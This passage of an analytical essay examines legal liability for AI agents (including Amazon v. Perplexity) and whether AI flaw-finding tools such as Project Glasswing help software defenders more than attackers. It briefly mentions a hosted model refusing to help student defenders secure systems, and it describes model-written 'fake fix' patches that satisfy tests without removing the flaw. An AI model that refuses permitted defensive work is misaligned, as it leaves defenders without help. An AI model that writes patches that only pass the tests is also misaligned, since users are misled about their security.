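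A provider can reasonably answer that an accomplice has to know what he is helping with, and that a company that processes a billion requests doesn't know about each one the way a consultant knows about his client. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies were not liable for a terrorist attack just because they knew the group behind it used their platforms. This defense is weaker once the provider's own classifier has flagged an account and the company has left it open. That gives providers an incentive to look less hard for misuse, since a plaintiff could use what they learn against them.

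*Sony* fits open-weight models better than it fits hosted agents. Once makers publish a model's weights, they have no more control over them than Sony had over a recorder in somebody's living room. The legal argument for holding a maker responsible is therefore stronger for hosted agents, which already have the most safeguards, than for open-weight models, which have none.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

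The leading American case about agents entering other companies' computers is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things at the customer's request. Amazon hadn't agreed to this and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to stop until the case was over, reasoning that a customer's permission couldn't replace Amazon's.

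The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers the western states, cancelled that order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges concluded it was the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the agent's help. They relied on how the product works. The agent takes screenshots of the page on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

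On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, as Yona reports. A software trade association supported the request, arguing that the decision creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The digital-rights group EFF had sided with Perplexity, arguing that users operate the tool. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest request, and the August ruling stands, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The dispute continues, because the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these two laws and sent the case back to the lower court.

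The ruling suggests that the user is the one who commits an unlawful entry, and it makes suing the agent's maker for hacking harder. It would not protect a thief who used an agent to enter someone else's account, since Perplexity's customers were entering their own. The judges also left open claims against makers for breach of contract and other wrongs, and said the result might be different for an agent that had more autonomy or contacted the website from its maker's servers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes their observation that Perplexity's agent "cannot operate wholly independently". Many newer agents run on their provider's computers for hours without the user's attention, and they resemble Perplexity's agent less each year.

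### AI laws aimed at larger disasters

The best-known laws about advanced AI hardly address this kind of misuse. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning serious harms that could spread widely through society. The accompanying code of practice counts help with cyberattacks among those risks, so makers have to consider whether their models could assist large-scale hacking. But the Act doesn't hold makers responsible for each customer's fraud, and its duties for people who use AI systems exclude personal, non-professional activity. National criminal law still governs false refund claims.

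California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a still higher threshold. It requires large developers to publish how they manage *catastrophic risks*, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

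The Flemish data theft shows how high that threshold is. With 1.2 million victims, the loss would have to be about $830 per person to reach $1 billion, and a leaked register number may not count as property damage. SB 53's definition also covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and BabidiGhost gave his agent about 200 orders a day, so his attack might not qualify. These laws may still reduce smaller crimes indirectly, because a classifier that a company builds to prevent a catastrophic attack will sometimes also stop someone trying to rob a recycling centre.

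## Do the same tools help defenders enough to offset the harm?

Refusals, account bans and laws are meant to stop people from misusing agents. Repairing the software they want to attack works even against someone who runs an open-weight model at home, because it removes the flaws the agent would exploit. Agents that find flaws for criminals can also find them for software companies, so AI might strengthen defences as much as attacks.

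### The case for the defenders

A software company has advantages over a thief. It has the source code, while the thief often has to probe a running system from outside. It can search for flaws before it releases the program, when there are no victims yet, and it can let an agent search for weeks without worrying about being noticed. One repair removes the flaw for every customer who installs it, but a thief who finds the same flaw still has to break into each customer's system separately.

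Any one version of a program also contains a limited number of flaws. If the company uses its model to find and repair every flaw that a thief's model could find, the thief's agent will find none, however cheap or persistent it is. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders". Fuzzers, the flaw-finding programs that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, are a precedent because they ended up helping defenders more than attackers.

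The usual objection is that defenders have to repair every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a company has repaired 90% of the flaws that attackers' agents can find. An attacker who finds one of these flaws at random has a 10% chance that it is still open, but an attacker who finds ten has a 65% chance that at least one is. If the company repairs 99%, the chance for the attacker who finds ten falls to about 10%.

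This arithmetic assumes that attackers find flaws at random, which they probably don't. In the trial with penetration testers, nearly all the assisted testers who reached the internal networks used the same entry point. A company that scans its software with a similar model will tend to find the same flaws as attackers' agents, so the remaining 1% or 10% should be the hardest to find.

The objection is therefore weaker than it sounds, at least for a company that acts on what it finds. But a known flaw stays dangerous until somebody has confirmed it, reported it, and written and released a patch, and every user has installed that patch. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others.

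### Finding flaws

Early evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs for flaws the organisers had planted and tried to repair them without human help. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, taking about 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The contest did not measure what happens after a patch passes the organisers' checks.

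Models have improved much since then. Their scores on CyberGym, an academic test of flaw-finding, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its strongest models to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also searches important open-source programs itself.

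Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Anthropic's model finds flaws better than other models do, and criticises the company for asking people to trust figures without the details. If ordinary models are just as good, more companies can search their own code, but criminals can search it too, and the head start that Glasswing gives its partners is worth less. The head start is short even by Anthropic's estimate. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, a period that begins this month.

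### Checking and reporting them

When a model searches a program for flaws, its findings may be real flaws, harmless oddities or mistakes. Somebody has to reproduce each one and judge how serious it is. For open-source software, the report then goes to the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers.

| Anthropic's open-source findings, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
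| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The figures come from a public dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) calls human review "the rate limiting step". Outside firms had looked at only 17% of the candidate flaws. The company has also held back confirmed flaws because nobody had time to report them. AI has made flaws so easy to find that people now spend their time working through the backlog of flaws to review and report.

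To spare maintainers the wait for human review, Anthropic has let them sign up since October for a scanner that sends them its reports unreviewed. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went directly to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with serious reports.

Unreviewed reports can waste a lot of a maintainer's time. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic sent 45 reports to Curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of the 34 that Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had gone through, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor vulnerabilities and nine still awaited a decision.

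That seems to contradict the dashboard, where the outside firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed. But the firms count a flaw as real even when someone has already reported it or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. Experts have also searched curl for years, so there may be little left to find. The share of useful reports for most other projects is probably between these extremes, but nobody has published it.

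Models also tend to overstate how severe flaws are. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the competing figures, mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer who can't trust the ratings has to read every report. In late October, because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources, curl stopped accepting private reports of minor and medium flaws and asked people to post them publicly instead.

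### Counting the repairs

The harshest assessment of Glasswing comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of findings and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so maintainers had fixed about 4% of the total. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this "a staggering failure".

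Anthropic hadn't replied by the time Poireault's article appeared, but its dashboard shows a much higher figure of 629 patches, or 12% of the reported flaws. Both this figure and the lower one came from Anthropic on the same day. KIberblick explains that the higher figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report, and that only 217 of those are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The higher figure is therefore the better measure of repairs.

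VulnCheck also reports that only 15 fixes arrived between early September and early November. The dashboard's count of fixes rose by about 200 over the same period, from the September total of 421 given in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

In another criticism, Garrity mistakenly takes the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found and repaired the flaws while Anthropic's reports sat in a queue. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same flaw as another of the company's own findings. These duplicates waste effort, but they don't mean that anyone else found the flaws first.

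Even on Anthropic's own figures, though, the backlog is growing quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Reported | Patched | Share patched | Still unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three flaws a day. If Anthropic stopped reporting today, maintainers would need almost four years at that pace to clear the rest. The real backlog is smaller, since some unreviewed reports are wrong, and many reports are only weeks old. Still, although the share of flaws patched has doubled, the number of known, unpatched flaws has tripled, and that number matters more than the share to an attacker who steals or rediscovers knowledge of them.

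The dashboard also leaves out many patches, because Glasswing's partners repair their own software without telling the public. Companies that used a related Anthropic product to scan their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic says they moved this quickly because they owned the code and had paid staff to repair it, with no outside volunteers to persuade. The argument that these tools help defenders enough to offset the harm assumes that software has an owner like this, but much of the internet depends on programs that don't.

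Garrity's other main finding is that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, compared with the six expected at the general rate of about 1.4%. He concludes that the flaws aren't very useful to criminals. But the count could also be low because defenders repaired the flaws before anyone else noticed them, and with numbers this small, the difference could be chance.

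### Writing a patch that works

Serious flaws found by Anthropic's model take two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked the company to slow its reports so they can catch up. Agents could shorten this delay by writing patches in minutes, but a patch may look right and still be wrong.

In the Australian gym case, the booking system let one member cancel another's reservation. A careless repair might only hide the cancel button on other people's bookings. A test that checks whether the button is gone would pass, but an agent could still cancel the booking by sending the request without the button. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) calls such a patch a *fake fix*.

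Their experiment is designed to catch fake fixes. Participants get a piece of flawed software and tests they can run as often as they like. After they submit their repair, the researchers run hidden tests that attack the same flaw in other ways. The full experiment will involve about 60 freelance developers, but the only results so far come from a pilot with eight doctoral students, who each tried to repair two programs by hand and two with the chatbot GPT-4o mini.

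| 16 attempts in each condition | By hand | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Program still worked | 9 | 8 |
| Program worked and the flaw was gone | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |

Biolo and colleagues expected the chatbot to produce more fake fixes, but the only two came from people working by hand. With so few cases, chance alone would produce that split about a quarter of the time, so the pilot can't show whether the chatbot makes fake fixes more or less common. The chatbot was also an old, small model, and it couldn't run the tests itself as an agent would. Perhaps the most useful observation is that the students knew little about the systems involved and accepted the chatbot's answers almost without checking, a habit that lets fake fixes through whenever the model is wrong.

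Stronger models don't remove the problem. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave six complicated real flaws to versions of ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with relaxed safeguards for security professionals. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and left the rest of the program's behaviour unchanged. Few patches met that standard. Many closed only one route, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause.

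The three researchers, from the password-manager company 1Password, conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to do damage than to repair known flaws. That claim is too broad to rest on six flaws chosen for their difficulty, and DARPA's contestants did much better on planted flaws. But the hard flaws are often the ones that matter most, and because everybody stops looking at a flaw that seems fixed, a fake fix is in one respect worse than no fix.

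### Releasing and installing the patch

Large companies are already releasing far more patches. One release by Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many as usual, according to Anthropic. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Microsoft credits language models for the volume.

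Each of those patches protects only the people who install it. Attackers can also get a hint from it by comparing the old program with the new one to see what the company changed. This used to take an expert, but agents can now do a good part of it.

Suppose a customer installs a patch 90 days after its release, and an attacker needs 30 days to work out an exploit from it. The customer is exposed for 60 days. If an agent lets the attacker do it in one day, the customer is exposed for 89 days and has to install the patch 29 days sooner to be as safe as before. The software company can't change this by using AI before the release.

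Ninety days is a fair assumption. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. A patch can break other software, so companies have reason to wait while they test it. Agents could do some of that testing, but there is little evidence yet that they have shortened the wait.

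### The PHP emergency

The whole sequence happened in public in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that researchers found some bugs in PHP in 2024 that looked worrying but that nobody could exploit, so its maintainers didn't fix them. In 2026 the security firm Calif used AI to help turn two of the bugs into working exploits and reported them to the PHP Foundation, which looks after the language.

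AI had shown that these bugs, which it hadn't found itself, were dangerous. That is a problem for every project with a list of old bugs that somebody once judged harmless. Those lists are often public, and an attacker's agent can read them as easily as a defender's agent can.

The maintainers planned to publish the flaws and the patches together, but the details leaked a day early, according to Poireault's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026). Someone else had apparently already known about the flaws. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patches came out.

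On the evening of 20 October, PHP's security team told everyone to get ready, and many owners took their websites offline to wait for the patches, which arrived the next day. By then, attackers were trying exploits they had written with AI, but none had succeeded, according to Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr, quoted in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large-scale attempts followed shortly after the release.

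Defenders and attackers seem to have moved at similar speeds. In *php2shell*, Deniz (2026) describes how his team patched more than 300 websites in 24 hours. He also mentions that a researcher took about 19 hours to break into an unpatched server set up as a challenge with a prize of $2,000 in Bitcoin. The researcher was an expert with an incentive. Still, an owner who acted within a day or so was probably in time, but waiting the usual three months was too long.

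Deniz's team was quick because it already had a list of the PHP version on each server and a way to update all the servers automatically. Many other teams spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had worked. An agent could help with each of these tasks, but an ordinary inventory would have done just as well.

The mass break-ins that people feared didn't happen. In late October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* confirmed that attackers could exploit the flaws but found no wave of attacks. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell whether the flaws were difficult to exploit or the frantic patching worked.

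The episode is moderately good evidence for the defenders' case. A friendly team recognised the danger before criminals are known to have used it, the patch was almost ready when the secret got out, and much of the internet reacted within a day. But that fast reaction took urgent warnings from dozens of government agencies, and Microsoft's 1,400 patches in the same month can't all get such warnings.

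The emergency also left some websites without an easy fix. PHP's maintainers no longer update versions 8.1 and older, which many servers still run. They published partial repairs for some of these versions, but only as source code, which takes some skill to apply. Someone who hasn't updated a website in years is unlikely to have that skill or to have heard the warning.

### Twice as many flaws

The number of software flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

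A steady percentage of a much larger number of recorded flaws means more exploited flaws. It gives about 1,400 for 2026, compared with fewer than 700 for 2025, when fewer than 50,000 flaws were recorded. If the share holds, attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws as a year ago, and an organisation that wants to be safe has to deal with twice as many urgent patches.

A doubling in the number of recorded flaws doesn't mean that break-ins have doubled. An attacker may use one flaw against ten thousand companies and another against a single ministry, but each adds one to the count. Most of the flaws were also in the software long before they were recorded. Recording a flaw is usually the first step towards removing it, so a high count can be a sign of a thorough clean-up.

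If finding flaws mainly helped defenders, however, the exploited share should fall as the total rises, because defenders would find and repair most of the extra flaws first. A steady share suggests that attackers have so far kept pace, though this is uncertain because some exploited flaws are discovered late and others never are.

The clean-up will help most if software eventually has fewer flaws left to find. Companies can now have a model check each new program before releasing it, which should reduce the number of new flaws. But coding agents also let people write far more software, including people who wouldn't recognise a flaw. The total number of flaws will fall only if this checking grows faster than the amount of new software, and nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

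### Who gets the benefit

A company that owns its code, employs security staff and updates its customers' software automatically can protect those customers within days of discovering a flaw. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla fit this description, as did most of the organisations that Anthropic admitted to Glasswing in June. Those organisations included providers of power, water and healthcare, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a typical one could affect more than 100 million people.

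Using agents to repair widely used software first makes sense, because one fix protects many organisations. A village school or a small manufacturer gets some of that benefit without doing anything, particularly if it rents its software from a company that runs and patches it centrally, so agents may help small organisations more than people expect.

The benefit doesn't extend to small organisations that have to secure their own systems. Such an organisation may run a program that its supplier abandoned, or a server that a former employee set up. It can't repair the code and may not know that a patch exists. If it asks a hosted model for help, the model may refuse, as happened to the student defenders. BabidiGhost got into one victim's systems through a flaw that had been public for years, so finding thousands of new flaws in Firefox would not have protected that victim.

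Lahousse found that other intruders seldom need an unknown flaw either, and often a password is enough. This limits how much better patching can achieve. For example, in the simple model's invented figures, agents raised incidents from 20 to 200. Suppose 60% of those incidents depend on a flaw that a patch would remove, and the other 40% on something else, such as a weak password.

| Patches that victims install | Incidents |
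|---|---|
| None of those they need | 200 |
| Half | 140 |
| All | 80 |

Even perfect patching leaves four times as many incidents as there were before agents. To reduce them further, victims would have to use login codes, change default passwords and keep records of who logs in. Anthropic recommends these measures and admits that its advice "is not new". Login codes stopped BabidiGhost's agent, and all of these measures work whether or not anyone finds the next flaw. Most cost little, so the main obstacle is that somebody has to be responsible for them.

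Over several years, defenders' advantages could well outweigh attackers' for software that has an active owner and updates itself. For the next year or two, attackers have the advantage against everything else, because they can use a new model the day they get it, while their targets need months to install fixes based on what defenders learned from it. A hospital with old equipment, for example, will go through this period of greater risk before it benefits from better defenses.

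### Crimes that don't need a flaw

All of this concerns break-ins. Patches can't stop a customer from falsely claiming that a parcel never arrived, because the lie doesn't exploit a vulnerability. The shop's complaints page accepts complaints, as its owner intended, and its software may have no flaws.

The same is true of fake reviews and false tax returns. A shop can ask for more proof, but then honest customers have to supply it too, whereas a good patch is almost no trouble for honest users. And when one shop discovers a dishonest customer, the next shop isn't protected unless the shops share information about people who may turn out to be innocent.

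AI can still help against fraud in other ways. At one of Glasswing's partner banks, Anthropic's model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank had staff, records of the customer's normal behaviour and a large sum at stake, unlike someone selling a second-hand bicycle to a convincing buyer's agent.

A victim of harassment has even less to repair. If a man has his agent write to a former partner every day from new accounts, each message reaches her because her mailbox is working properly. She can block the accounts one by one, or use a filter that might also block messages her lawyer sends.
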